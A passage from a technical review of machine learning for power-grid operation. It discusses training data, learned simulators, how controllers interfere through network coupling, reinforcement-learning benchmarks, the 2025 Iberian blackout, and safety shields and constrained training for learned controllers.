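All the methods had trouble with line limits. On the 57-bus grid, a popular test case, flows almost never reached these limits, so a model that never predicts an overload there may not have learned to avoid one. Baù and colleagues measured the datasets but did not train models on them, so it is unclear how much a better score improves a controller. The criteria also reward variety, which can make a dataset less realistic. For example, a dataset that gives every level of demand equal weight contains far more extreme days than a real year.

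Optimal power flow data also contain no overloaded lines, because the solver enforces every limit. Rivera and colleagues removed the limits on line flows and on voltages at load buses, so their benchmark can include states that an operator would need to correct. They also shuffled generator costs to vary which generators run, removed up to two components at a time, and raised power levels step by step until the equations had no solution. The last solvable points form a separate set of hard cases.

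Newer tools for generating training data add realism or speed. *GENCO* presents one such tool, gridfm-datakit, and compares data libraries on features such as realistic load profiles, correlation between places and outages of more than two components. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) trains a model to propose operating points for a requested demand and number of running generators, including cases with one or two lines out. A conventional solver then checks each proposal. The training set contained only points that the solver could solve, so the model had no examples of collapse to learn from.

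### Too many channels, or too few

Using fewer inputs should reduce the number of combinations. Hassani and colleagues tested this approach for fault diagnosis on the 118-bus grid. Voltage, frequency and phase angle at each bus made 354 channels. A classifier had to distinguish 70 conditions: 31 load losses, 19 generator outages, 19 short circuits at generators, and normal operation.

With all 354 channels, three standard classifiers averaged 38 to 56 percent accuracy. The average accuracy of a support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing boundaries between them, fell from 75 percent with almost no noise to 35 percent when the noise had a tenth of the signal's power.

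Extra channels can make a fault harder for a nearest-neighbour classifier to detect, because the classifier adds up the squared differences between a new reading and each stored one across all channels. With *N* channels and noise of standard deviation σ in each, noise alone makes that sum vary by about 2σ²√(2N). A fault that affects only one channel must therefore shift it by about 3σ to stand out among 10 channels, but by more than 7σ among 354.

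Selecting the most informative channels raised the three averages to between 68 and 74 percent. Dimension reduction instead combines all channels into a few new variables. Hassani and colleagues conclude that selection works better, because it averaged 70 percent over all methods, compared with 62 percent for dimension reduction. But one reduction method scored only about 41 percent, which lowered the average for dimension reduction. The best combination of method and classifier averaged 85 percent, and it used a dimension-reduction method that members of the team had developed earlier.

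These scores probably overstate accuracy on new faults. Each dataset contains one simulated 25-millisecond event per condition, cut into 250 samples. Any evaluation that covers all 70 conditions must therefore train and test the model on different moments of the same events.

The comparison also could not show the main danger of discarding channels, because every condition had the same number of samples. Suppose a real archive holds 10,000 events, and only one channel reveals a fault that occurred five times. Dropping that channel lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which would hardly affect a selection program's choice. Principal component analysis, a common reduction method, keeps the combinations of channels that vary most. If ordinary channels have a variance of 1 and this one stays flat except for a jump of 10 units in those five events, its variance is about 0.05,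 so the method would probably treat it as noise.

Simulated data can completely hide a measurement channel's importance if developers never simulated the fault it is needed to recognise. In the Erlangen protection studies, for example, losing one phase's measurements looked harmless until the simulations included unsymmetrical faults. Developers can reduce the risk by judging a selection of channels by the fault it recognises worst instead of by its average performance, but this works only for faults they have thought of.

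### Learned simulators on unseen topologies

Faster simulation would let training data cover more cases. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition that the French transmission operator RTE and the research institute IRT SystemX ran for machine-learning models to replace power-flow software. Checking the next 24 hours of a real grid's operation takes millions of simulations, and operators repeat the check every 15 minutes.

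The competition used a 118-substation grid with 30 percent wind and solar power. The 300,000 training cases had at most one line disconnected. One test set also had one line out, and another had two lines out in the same region, which never occurred in training. An entry earned two points for a small error and one for a tolerable error on each of six predicted quantities (current, power and voltage at both ends of each line). It was scored the same way on eight physical rules, such as zero flow on disconnected lines. Speed counted for 40 percent of the total score.

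| Entry | Speed-up | Accuracy, one line out (of 12) | Accuracy, two lines out (of 12) | Physical rules (of 16) | Total score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver, optimised for outage checks | 3.8× | 12 | 12 | 16 | 62.5 |
| Arizona State University | 7.9× | 12 | 12 | 13 | 64.2 |
| Xi'an Jiaotong University | 9.7× | 12 | 10 | 8 | 57.9 |
| University of Toronto | 12.4× | 8 | 4 | 5 | 41.2 |

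Only the winner beat the conventional solver, and it still solves the power-flow equations. Its neural network provides starting values for the voltage angles, and a numerical method then solves many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Poor starting values slow this method but usually don't make it less accurate, which explains why the unseen topologies did no harm. The winner was about twice as fast as the optimised conventional solver.

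The Toronto entry predicted the results directly from data and lost half its accuracy points when a second line went out. Its score for consistency with physical laws was the same on both test sets, so that score did not reflect the drop in accuracy.

Some rules also conflicted in practice. The Xi'an entry set the flow on disconnected lines to zero, then adjusted all flows so that power balanced at every bus. It still broke the rule that disconnected lines carry no flow more often than the winning entry did, probably because the adjustment put some flow back on them.

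A combined score can rank a useless model highly. One entry earned full marks for speed and none for accuracy, yet would have come third with 47.7 percent if the organisers had not removed it. The generalisation test was also mild, since it added only one more outage on the same grid. Leyli-abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions remain specific to their use case.

### Using a model to choose what to simulate

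A learned model can also decide which cases deserve a full simulation, so that its own answer is never the final one. Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tested this for faults on grids supplied entirely by renewable energy. In *Predicting the Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids Using Machine Learning* (Nauck, Büttner and colleagues, 2026), each bus has a probability

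p = V\* / V

where *V* is the number of simulated disturbances at that bus and *V\** the number after which voltage and frequency stay within permitted limits everywhere on the grid.

The team created 1,000 artificial grids with 70 to 80 buses and simulated 1,000 disturbances at each bus. The simulations took about 50 processor hours per grid, whereas the trained model needs less than a second. They also confirmed that some smaller disturbances caused failures where larger ones did not, so it would be a mistake to pick only the largest.

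A graph neural network, which receives the layout of the whole grid, explained 96.7 percent of the variation in *p* between buses on new artificial grids. A model given only information about each bus and its adjoining lines explained 63 percent. On the IEEE-96 test grid, which has a different layout, the graph network still explained 89.7 percent, and its ranking of the buses had a correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking. That grid has only 72 buses, and Nauck and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from it.

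An operator with time to simulate ten buses in full needs to know how many of the ten most dangerous ones the model ranks in its top ten. A correlation over all 72 buses does not show this, because a model can rank the safe buses almost perfectly and still misplace one of the worst. Simulating a few randomly chosen buses that the model ranks as safe would help reveal such misses. The probabilities also depend on the simulated disturbances, for which the team drew voltages evenly between zero and normal. Real faults follow a different distribution, so a bus that ranks as dangerous here may rarely cause trouble in practice, and the reverse is also possible.

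## How coupling spreads the effect of one action across the network

A controller that changes the flow on one line or the voltage at one bus also affects the rest of the grid. Any change in generation, load or switching alters flows elsewhere, sometimes on lines that belong to another operator. When a plant injects reactive power, the voltage usually rises most at its own bus and by smaller amounts at the buses around it. A learned controller therefore has to learn how each action affects the whole network, and those effects change whenever a switch opens.

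### Transfer and outage factors

A *transfer factor* is the share of an injection that flows on a particular line. Injected power must leave the network somewhere, so engineers specify both its entry and exit points. In the three-bus triangle, 60 of the 90 MW sent from bus 1 to bus 3 flows on the direct line, so the transfer factor is 2/3 on line 1–3 and 1/3 on each of lines 1–2 and 2–3.

An *outage factor* is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line. It can be calculated from transfer factors with a thought experiment. Suppose line *k* carries a flow *f* and is about to trip. Leave it closed, but inject an extra amount Δ at its sending end and withdraw Δ at its receiving end. If Δ is chosen so that line *k* carries exactly Δ, the extra power goes in at one end and out at the other, and the rest of the grid behaves as if the line were open. With *p_k* as the transfer factor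 of line *k* for power sent between its own ends, this requires

f + p_k Δ = Δ, so Δ = f / (1 − p_k)

The flow on another line *l* changes by p_l Δ, which makes its outage factor

p_l / (1 − p_k)

For the loss of line 1–3, this gives (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1. All 60 MW moves to the detour, which then carries 90 MW. This result is obvious because the triangle has only one detour, but the formula also works for a grid with thousands of lines. It ignores losses and voltage changes, and it is undefined when p_k = 1, which happens when line *k* is the only link between two parts of the grid.

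Switching inside a substation can have the same effect as an outage. Many substations have two busbars, the metal conductors to which lines, generators and loads connect. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* illustrates how moving some of these elements to the other busbar splits the substation in two and redistributes the flows. Suppose a controller at bus 2 puts line 1–2 on one busbar and line 2–3 on the other. Power can no longer take the detour through bus 2, so line 1–3 carries all 90 MW. A controller with readings only from its own substation would not detect a problem on line 1–3, because that line does not touch bus 2. It would detect only that the two lines at bus 2 are empty.

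### How one wrong switch status causes a wrong action elsewhere

If every line is rated at 80 MW and line 1–3 is opened, all 90 MW goes through bus 2, and lines 1–2 and 2–3 each exceed their rating by 10 MW. Each megawatt cut from the transfer between bus 1 and bus 3 reduces the flow on both lines by a full megawatt, so the right correction is to cut the transfer by 10 MW, either by starting generation at bus 3 or, if there is none, by disconnecting customers there.

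Suppose the control centre's record still shows line 1–3 as closed. The controller receives correct readings of 90 MW from the other two lines, but it uses their old transfer factor of 1/3. It expects only a third of a megawatt of relief per megawatt cut, so it orders a cut of

10 / (1/3) = 30 MW

This clears the overload, but because the record of one line was wrong, it cuts 20 MW more than necessary from customers at bus 3.

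In the next cycle, the controller can undo even the useful part of the disconnection. The two lines now carry 60 MW, 20 MW below their rating. With the wrong factor, the controller calculates that there is room for another 60 MW of transfer. If it is also designed to reconnect customers when there is room, it restores all 30 MW and overloads the lines again. It could keep disconnecting and reconnecting customers until someone corrects the record.

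The opposite mistake makes a controller do too little. If 135 MW flows from bus 1 to bus 3 with all lines closed, line 1–3 carries 90 MW. If the record wrongly shows line 1–2 as open, the controller calculates that each megawatt cut will reduce the flow on line 1–3 by a full megawatt, and it orders a cut of 10 MW. The flow actually falls by only 6.7 MW. This error is less serious because each further round of measurement and correction reduces the remaining overload to a third of its previous size.

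If nobody corrects an overload, it can start a *cascade*, in which each failure causes the next. In the triangle without line 1–3, if line 1–2 also tripped, bus 3 would black out. On a larger grid, the tripped line's flow moves to other lines according to their outage factors, and any of them may overload in turn.

### Controllers that work alone but not together

Controllers can also interfere with each other when all their data are correct. Suppose a controller corrects 120 percent of a voltage error in each round. After the first round −20 percent of the error is left, after the second 4 percent, and the voltage soon settles. Now a second, identical controller at a nearby plant responds to the same voltage at the same time. Together they correct 240 percent, which leaves −140 percent, then 196 percent, and the error keeps growing. For *n* controllers that each correct a share *k*, the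 error after each round is

e(t+1) = (1 − nk) e(t)

The voltage settles only if *nk* is between 0 and 2. If it starts at 0.98 per unit and the target is 1.00, the pair moves it to 1.028, then 0.961, then 1.055, which is outside the acceptable range.

Most pairs of controllers are less tightly coupled than this. If each controller moves the other's voltage by a fraction *c* of the amount it moves its own, the pair settles only if k(1 + c) is below 2. When k is 120 percent, *c* must be below two thirds. Two controllers can therefore be stable for years and then start to oscillate after a switching action brings them electrically closer.

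Delays narrow the margin further. If the controllers act on measurements that are one round old, the error follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − nk e(t−1)

and settles only if *nk* is below 1, half the earlier limit. The single controller that corrected 120 percent was stable with fresh data, but with this delay its oscillations grow by about 10 percent a round. The voltage control hierarchy in France, Italy and China reduces such conflicts by making each level much slower than the one below it, so that the faster one can settle first.

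A recent microgrid model seems to offer a more realistic example, though it does not quite show that coupling destabilises parts that were stable alone. In *A Control-Oriented Framework for Coupling Physics-Based and Data-Driven Models*, Makusha, Abadie and Docimo (2026) connected a circuit model of solar panels, a battery and their converters to a small neural network that represents a data centre's cooling. They tested two versions of the extra current that the data centre draws as it warms up. The system was stable with one version and unstable with the other, in which warm equipment feeds current back into the microgrid.

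The evidence for the instability is weak. In a model that advances in steps, an *eigenvalue* is a factor by which a disturbance multiplies at each step, so the disturbance grows if the eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size. Three of the model's eigenvalues were about 1.000003. With steps of a millisecond, such a disturbance would take nearly four minutes to double. Makusha and colleagues acknowledge that numerical error could explain the result. The state they analysed also has a negative voltage and a battery charge below zero, both impossible in practice. They did not calculate eigenvalues for the separate parts, and they chose the neural network's parameters by hand instead of training it on a real data centre.

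The paper's better-supported finding is that modelling the microgrid alone can give the wrong operating point. To do so, the team had to assume how much current the cooling would draw, and they used 20.5 amperes. In the stable coupled version, the voltage and resistance imply about 44 amperes. An engineer who tested a controller on the separate microgrid model could therefore be testing it at the wrong load.

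### Learning while others learn

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of interference, because a controller's behaviour changes during training. From the point of view of controller 1, the other controllers are part of the environment. If controller 2 chooses its action *a₂* in state *s* with probability π₂(a₂ | s), controller 1 experiences the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s)

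where the sum runs over all actions *a₂*. The grid's physics, the first factor, stays the same. The second factor changes every time controller 2 learns something, so what controller 1 learned last week may no longer hold.

Suppose two controllers both ignore a shared voltage error. If each is then fully retrained against the other's current behaviour, both learn to correct the whole error, and together they produce an equal error in the opposite direction. When one controller corrects everything, the best response for the other is to do nothing, so the next retraining makes both do nothing again. Small, gradual updates would avoid this cycle, but an operator who later retrains one controller still changes the problem that the other was trained for.

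Delays make it harder to learn which action caused which result. In the *MARL2GRID-TR* simulations (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a line disconnects only after more than three consecutive five-minute steps above its limit. By then, every controller has had several more chances to act. The controllers also share the penalty, so one that caused an overload in a distant zone gets the same signal as one that tried to relieve it.

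Large differences between training runs may be a sign of a moving target. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five generating companies that learned to bid in the same electricity market. Their combined daily profit averaged £395,000 over five training runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from £291,000 to £500,000. For a fixed bidding rule, the interval was £297,000 to £309,000. However, results often vary between runs even when a single controller learns alone, and the experiment does not separate this variation from the effect of a moving target.

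### How learned controllers perform on larger grids

A single substation already offers a large choice of actions. With two busbars and *m* connected elements, the number of possible rearrangements is

2^(m−1) − 1

which gives 63 for seven elements and more than 65,000 for seventeen. Marchesini and colleagues divided the switching on a 118-bus grid among eleven controllers, or "agents" as this field calls them. One of them still had 65,706 of the roughly 73,300 actions, while the smallest had 52. If all eleven act at once, there are about 2 × 10³⁰ combinations. Redispatch is much simpler in this respect, because each generator adds one adjustable number.

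*RL2Grid* and *MARL2GRID-TR* both measure survival, the share of a simulated episode that passes before demand goes unmet or part of the grid disconnects. The table compares a single controller that receives data from the whole grid with several controllers that each manage a zone.

| Task | Doing nothing | Simple rule | Single controller | Several controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL2Grid, switching, 14 buses | – | – | 0.74, or 0.99 with an idle rule | – |
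| RL2Grid, switching, 118 buses | – | – | 0.15 at best, or 0.28 with a rule | – |
| MARL2GRID-TR, switching, 14 buses | 0.18 | – | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| MARL2GRID-TR, switching, 118 buses | – | – | – | Near 0 |
| MARL2GRID-TR, redispatch, 118 buses | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

RL2Grid tried out switching actions in simulation for 72 hours, ranked them by how long the grid survived, and gave the controllers in these tests only the best 50. Even with this much smaller set of actions, no version kept the 118-bus grid running for more than 28 percent of a month on average. The 48-hour limit on computing time may partly explain this, because it left the versions with added rules with considerably fewer training steps.

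Under the *idle rule*, a controller does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. On the 14-bus grid, the rule raised the survival of one algorithm from 0.74 to 0.99 and of another from 0.07 to 0.86. Unnecessary switching therefore caused a large share of the failures. But when several controllers learned together under a similar rule, their survival fell to about 0.20. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the rule left them too few chances to practise coordinated switching.

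MARL2GRID-TR credits decentralisation for a 14-bus test in which several controllers did twice as well as one. The RL2Grid result makes this less convincing, because a single controller reached 0.99 on the same grid with a smaller menu of actions and the idle rule. On 118 buses, the decentralised switching controllers lasted only a few steps. In the redispatch test on that grid, a controller that never acted survived 29 percent of the week, so learned switching was probably worse than leaving the switches alone. Marchesini and colleagues found that actions which gave lines more spare capacity locally often overloaded distant lines, which had not happened on 14 buses.

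Learned redispatch clearly beat the simple rule, which reconnects lines when it can and otherwise does nothing. The single controller did best but needed about 10 million training steps, while the group learned more in the first 3 million. Both still lost the grid well before the end of an average week. (Survival scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable on 118 buses. RL2Grid's best redispatch score was only 0.25, but a quarter of its 28-day episode is as long as a whole episode in MARL2GRID-TR.)

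PowerZooJax shows what happens when a controller's reward leaves out line limits. The task was to decide every half hour which of 54 generators on a 118-bus grid should run. One controller learned only to minimise cost. Another, with *constrained* training, also received a penalty that grew as long as violations continued. The merit-order rule starts the cheapest generators first until they cover demand plus a 5 percent reserve.

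| Method | Cost (£ million per day) | Steps with overloads | With line ratings cut to 85% | With 15% more demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, cost only | 1.58 | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit-order rule | 2.89 | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| Learned, constrained | 3.50 | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | 4.34 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The cost-only controller was the cheapest because it overloaded lines and also left too little reserve in 7 percent of steps. The constrained controller halved overloads compared with the merit-order rule, cost 21 percent more, and always kept enough reserve. But it fell far short of its target of zero overloads, especially when lines had less capacity than in training.

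Constrained training did not help consistently. In RL2Grid's 14-bus test, the constrained controllers overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones. In MARL2GRID-TR, constraints cut the group's survival from 0.79 to 0.19 or 0.04, depending on the constraint. The MARL2GRID-TR paper calls compliance with the constraints promising, but a grid that collapses early also has less time to accumulate overloads. On a 33-bus feeder in PowerZooJax, the constrained controller caused about fifty times as many voltage violations as the ordinary one. Pan and colleagues explain that the training program has little left to learn from once violations become rare.

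They also tested twelve learned controllers for batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus feeder. Even without control, the feeder stayed within the usual voltage limits. With tighter limits, violations occurred in 8.7 of 48 steps without control, 6.0 with droop control (a fixed rule that responds to voltage deviations) and 4.9 with the learned controllers. This is a modest gain. The test covered only low voltages, because no bus rose above nominal voltage even with twice the solar capacity.

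### Graph networks, zones and shared data

A graph neural network represents buses as points and lines as connections. In each layer, every bus combines its own data with data from its neighbours, so the model does not have to learn which parts of the grid are close together. This structure helped Nauck and colleagues predict the effects of faults, but the evidence that it helps with control is weaker. RL2Grid recommends graph networks but does not test them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2023) combined them with a hierarchy of controllers, which performed about as well as a single controller.

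Graph networks also have two weaknesses that come directly from coupling. A graph network with three layers passes information across only three lines, but an action may overload a line much further away. The graph network also takes its connections from the recorded topology, so if the record shows line 1–3 as closed when it is open, the graph network passes information along a path that carries no power.

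Dividing the grid into zones gives each controller a smaller problem. Marchesini and colleagues drew zones with strong connections inside and weak ones between them, as grid operators do. This limits the effect of one zone's actions on other zones but does not remove it, and the method could not split the one zone with 65,706 actions. Zones also depend on the topology, because a line outage can send power through a neighbouring zone that it previously bypassed.

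A coordinator can prevent zones from acting against each other. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), regional controllers propose actions and a central controller selects which to carry out. This stops two controllers from correcting the same error at once. But a region may have to wait during a widespread disturbance, and a bad central decision affects every region.

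Sharing more data is the most obvious remedy, but the results are mixed. In MARL2GRID-TR, the controller with data from the whole grid did better at redispatch but worse at switching on the 14-bus grid. This comparison does not isolate the value of information, because more data also means more inputs to learn from, and the number of controllers changed too. Shared data can also spread faults. Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, point out that cooperative learned controllers rely on shared measurements and communication. If three plants use the same voltage reading and it is 2 percent too low, all three will raise a voltage that was already correct.

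### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, 2026). The event shows how a voltage problem can spread through a real grid faster than operators can respond, although no learned controller was involved. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published its expert panel's final report on the blackout in March 2026.

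Voltages in Spain began to vary more at around 09:00, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, an article on the panel's earlier factual report. The first plants tripped at 12:32. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain suddenly lost more than 2.5 GW of wind, solar and solar-thermal generation, equal to about a tenth of its load. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt network then rose above 435 kilovolts, almost 9 percent over nominal, and more plants disconnected. Digital Substation reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 MW of load in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

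Each disconnection can cause the next because many plants hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When one of them trips, it stops absorbing, the voltage rises nearby, and protective devices may disconnect other plants. If each gigawatt lost causes another *r* gigawatts to trip, an initial loss *L* grows to

L(1 + r + r² + …) = L / (1 − r)

as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.5, a loss of 2.5 GW would end at 5 GW. Once *r* reaches 1, the losses continue until no generation is left. This is a simplification, since *r* changes as the voltage rises, but it shows why a grid can absorb many disturbances and then collapse after one that is only slightly larger.

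PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that the panel attributed the blackout to at least 15 factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and differences in how voltage was regulated. Conditions also differed between voltage levels. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says small solar installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage is within limits. A controller with only transmission data could therefore classify the grid as safe while rooftop solar panels were disconnecting.

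A learned controller running on Jiangsu's five-minute cycle could have missed the entire cascade. To prevent it, the controller would have had to act in the hours before, when voltages were already fluctuating, and the plants would have had to follow its orders. Modern Power Systems reports measurements from central and south-western Spain in which plants provided a different amount of reactive power than requested.

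## Safeguards that constrain or override a learned controller

One wrong command from a learned controller can overload a distant line within a single control cycle, so most designs include safeguards. Some restrict what the controller can learn, some check each command before it is sent, and some keep a conventional controller ready to take over. Their guarantees all depend on assumptions, usually including that the grid model is correct.

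### Simulating each action before it goes out

A safety shield is a separate check on a learned controller's actions. The usual version works like this:

1. The controller receives the state of the grid and proposes an action.
2. A power-flow program calculates the line flows that would result.
3. If every line stays below a threshold, the order goes out.
4. Otherwise the shield blocks the action and substitutes another, often "do nothing".

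If the simulation is accurate, the safeguard blocks any action that would overload a line, however badly the controller was trained. Engineers can rely on this without understanding the neural network.

The action a shield substitutes matters as much as its check. Suppose line 1–3 of the triangle carries 60 MW, above its 50 MW limit, and the controller proposes to move 12 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2, which would lower the flow to 56 MW. The shield blocks this action because the flow would still exceed the limit, and substitutes doing nothing, which leaves the flow at 60 MW. A better rule would also accept actions that reduce an existing overload.

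A shield that enforces the N-1 rule must also simulate the loss of each component. On the 118-bus grid with 186 branches, that takes 187 power flows per proposed action, or about 0.2 seconds at one millisecond each. Searching all of the roughly 73,300 switching actions for the best substitute would take almost four hours, so shields search only a short list.

### A shield tested on Grid2Op

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator for grid control. Malik trained controllers on a 14-bus grid, tested them on that grid with and without a forced line outage, and then tested them on a larger grid without retraining. The paper reports that the larger grid has 118 buses and 59 lines, but a connected grid of 118 buses needs at least 117 lines. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or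 about 17 hours at Grid2Op's usual five minutes per step. According to the appendix, a controller could only do nothing or disconnect one line, and the shield blocked any action that would load a line above 98 percent of its limit.

A "flat" controller chooses actions directly. In the "hierarchical" design, an upper level proposes a goal for the topology and a lower level carries it out. In the table, a peak loading of 1 means that a line is at its limit.

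| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, normal | Flat | 164 | 0.92 | – |
| 14 buses, normal | Flat with shield | 188 | 0.89 | – |
| 14 buses, normal | Random actions with shield | 102 | 0.96 | – |
| 14 buses, line outage | Flat | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Flat with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
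| Larger unseen grid | Flat | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger unseen grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger unseen grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger unseen grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The best evidence for the shield is that, with it, the flat controller survived three times as long after an outage. But peak loading still averaged 1.14, so lines ran well above their limits, although the paper describes those limits as hard constraints that the shield enforces. This may be because, according to the appendix, the shield replaces a blocked action with "do nothing", which cannot clear an overload caused by the outage. The main text instead describes a search for a corrective action.

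A shield that checks each action and blocks bad ones does not make the controller choose good ones. Random actions behind a shield did worse than a trained controller without one. A line disconnection can also pass this check when judged on its own, yet leave the grid with fewer paths for power during the next disturbance.

The hierarchical controller's perfect survival is weak evidence for the shield's value, because the shield blocked only one action in every four episodes. The outage test did not include the same controller without a shield or a controller that never acts. When the only possible actions are disconnections, a controller that has learned to act rarely might do just as well.

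On the larger grid, all four versions survived to the end, including the flat controller without a shield. The test was therefore too easy to separate them, though Malik presents the results as evidence that the design generalises. In another test, on an unseen grid that Malik does not name, the proposed controller lasted 190 steps on average.

The shield also had complete observations and used the simulator's own model, which a real control centre would not have. Malik acknowledges that real use would need a fast substitute model or conservative approximations, and that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that develop later.

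### Penalties and constraints in training

A controller that has learned to respect the limits needs fewer corrections. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the main ways to teach this. The simplest is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but the right penalty size is hard to find.

Suppose moving generation from bus 1 to bus 2 costs $20 per megawatt, and the reward falls by λ dollars for each megawatt of overload on line 1–3. Each megawatt moved takes a third of a megawatt off the line, which reduces the penalty by λ/3 dollars. Clearing the overload therefore raises the reward only if λ is above 60. With λ = 50, the controller learns to leave the line overloaded. For a line relieved by only a tenth of a megawatt per megawatt moved, λ would have to be above 200. Su and colleagues note that too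 large a penalty makes the controller overly cautious and discourages exploration.

*Lagrangian relaxation*, the most common method of constrained training for power systems, adjusts the penalty automatically. The controller maximises

J_R − λ (J_h − ε)

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_h the expected total violation and ε the amount allowed. The training program raises λ while J_h is above ε and lowers it when J_h is below. The method is easy to add to existing algorithms, but it does not strictly guarantee that the controller stays within the limits, and it can oscillate around them.

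A limit on the total also permits large violations if they are short. For example, suppose a controller's overload must average no more than 0.5 MW over the 288 five-minute steps of a day. The controller can meet this limit by keeping every line within its rating for 23 hours and overloading one line by 12 MW for the remaining hour.

A *barrier function* instead adds a term such as log(m)/t to the reward, where *m* is the remaining margin to the limit and *t* is a constant. The term falls towards minus infinity as the margin disappears, so the controller keeps the grid well away from the limit, often further than necessary. The logarithm is also undefined once the grid exceeds a limit, as it may right after an outage.

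Robust training adds an adversary that picks the worst disturbance or model error within a set range. This helps when the grid model is slightly wrong, but it tends to reduce average performance, and developers have to decide in advance how wrong the model might be.

The field cases that Su and colleagues describe are in power plants and buildings. DeepThermal used Lagrangian relaxation in four coal-fired plants in China and raised combustion efficiency by up to about 0.5 percent in tests of 60 to 90 minutes. In Google's data-centre cooling, a local control system verifies the learned controller's actions before they are carried out. None of these cases involves power flows through a network. Su and colleagues consider safe reinforcement learning unsuitable for relay protection and for core dispatch with strict safety requirements.

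### Moving an action to the nearest allowed one

Projection corrects an action instead of blocking it. If the controller proposes *ã*, a program finds the action *a* that minimises

‖a − ã‖² subject to hᵢ(s, a) ≤ 0 for every limit i

where hᵢ is positive when action *a* in state *s* would break limit *i*. In the earlier example, the controller proposed to move 12 MW, which left line 1–3 at 56 MW. The flow after moving *y* megawatts is 60 − y/3, so the nearest allowed action is to move 30 MW. Projection orders that shift, whereas the simple shield did nothing.

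The optimisation takes time, especially with many limits. A faster version, the *safety layer*, approximates each limit as a linear function of the action. If at most one limit is exceeded, a short formula gives the correction. However, an outage can overload several lines at once, and the linear approximation can be poor on a strongly non-linear grid.

Su and colleagues cite a projection-based design for distribution grids that achieved a 100 percent safety rate, but they warn that even methods with hard guarantees can allow brief violations if the model doesn't match the grid. In the domain-randomisation example, a shift of 30 MW left line 1–3 overloaded because its reactance was 20 percent below the database value. To allow for this error, projection would need a limit about 7 percent below the real one, so the 2 percent margin in Malik's shield would be too small.

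### Voltage controllers that are stable by design

A shield that looks one step ahead can miss oscillations between controllers, because each swing may be within limits while the swings grow. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, prevent this by restricting the form of the neural network. In each round, the inverters of solar plants move their reactive power part of the way towards a learned target:

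q(t+1) = q(t) + ε (φ(v(t)) − q(t))

Here *q* lists the reactive power of all inverters, *v* the voltages, and φ(v) the targets. The step size ε is between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that the voltages settle if two conditions hold. One is that φ is *monotone*, meaning that for any two sets of voltages *v* and *v′*,

(φ(v) − φ(v′))ᵀ (v − v′) ≤ 0

Roughly, the controllers taken together must respond to higher voltages with less reactive power. An individual controller may deviate from this if others compensate. The steps must also be small enough, with ε below 1 and below

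2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)

where *L* is the steepest slope of φ and ‖X‖ measures how strongly reactive power affects the voltages.

The first condition holds however the neural network is trained, because the network computes a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the voltages and the targets are the negative of that function's slope, which is always monotone.

On a single bus where L‖X‖ = 2.4, an inverter that jumps all the way to its target (ε = 1) multiplies the distance from the settled voltage by −2.4 each round, so the swings grow. The formula requires ε below 0.30. With ε = 0.25, the factor is 1 − 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.15, and the voltage settles quickly. But ‖X‖ depends on the topology. If switching made the voltage three times as sensitive, the same step size would give a factor of −1.05 and the swings would slowly grow.

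The proof uses a linear approximation of the power-flow equations and assumes that loads stay constant while the voltages settle. For the full equations, the proof guarantees stability only near the settled point, and Yuan and colleagues leave the size of that region to future work. The proof also does not guarantee that the voltages settle within their limits.

The test simulated the campus microgrid of the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses and 13 controllable solar plants. The controllers learned to imitate optimal power-flow solutions for 22 days of February 2020. The score for a test day combined voltage deviations with power losses, and lower was better. The score was 2.38 without control, 0.772 when each controller used only its own voltage, and 0.699 when all 13 shared their readings. An optimal power flow with data from the whole network scored 0.456. Yuan and colleagues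 attribute part of the remaining gap to the monotonicity requirement.

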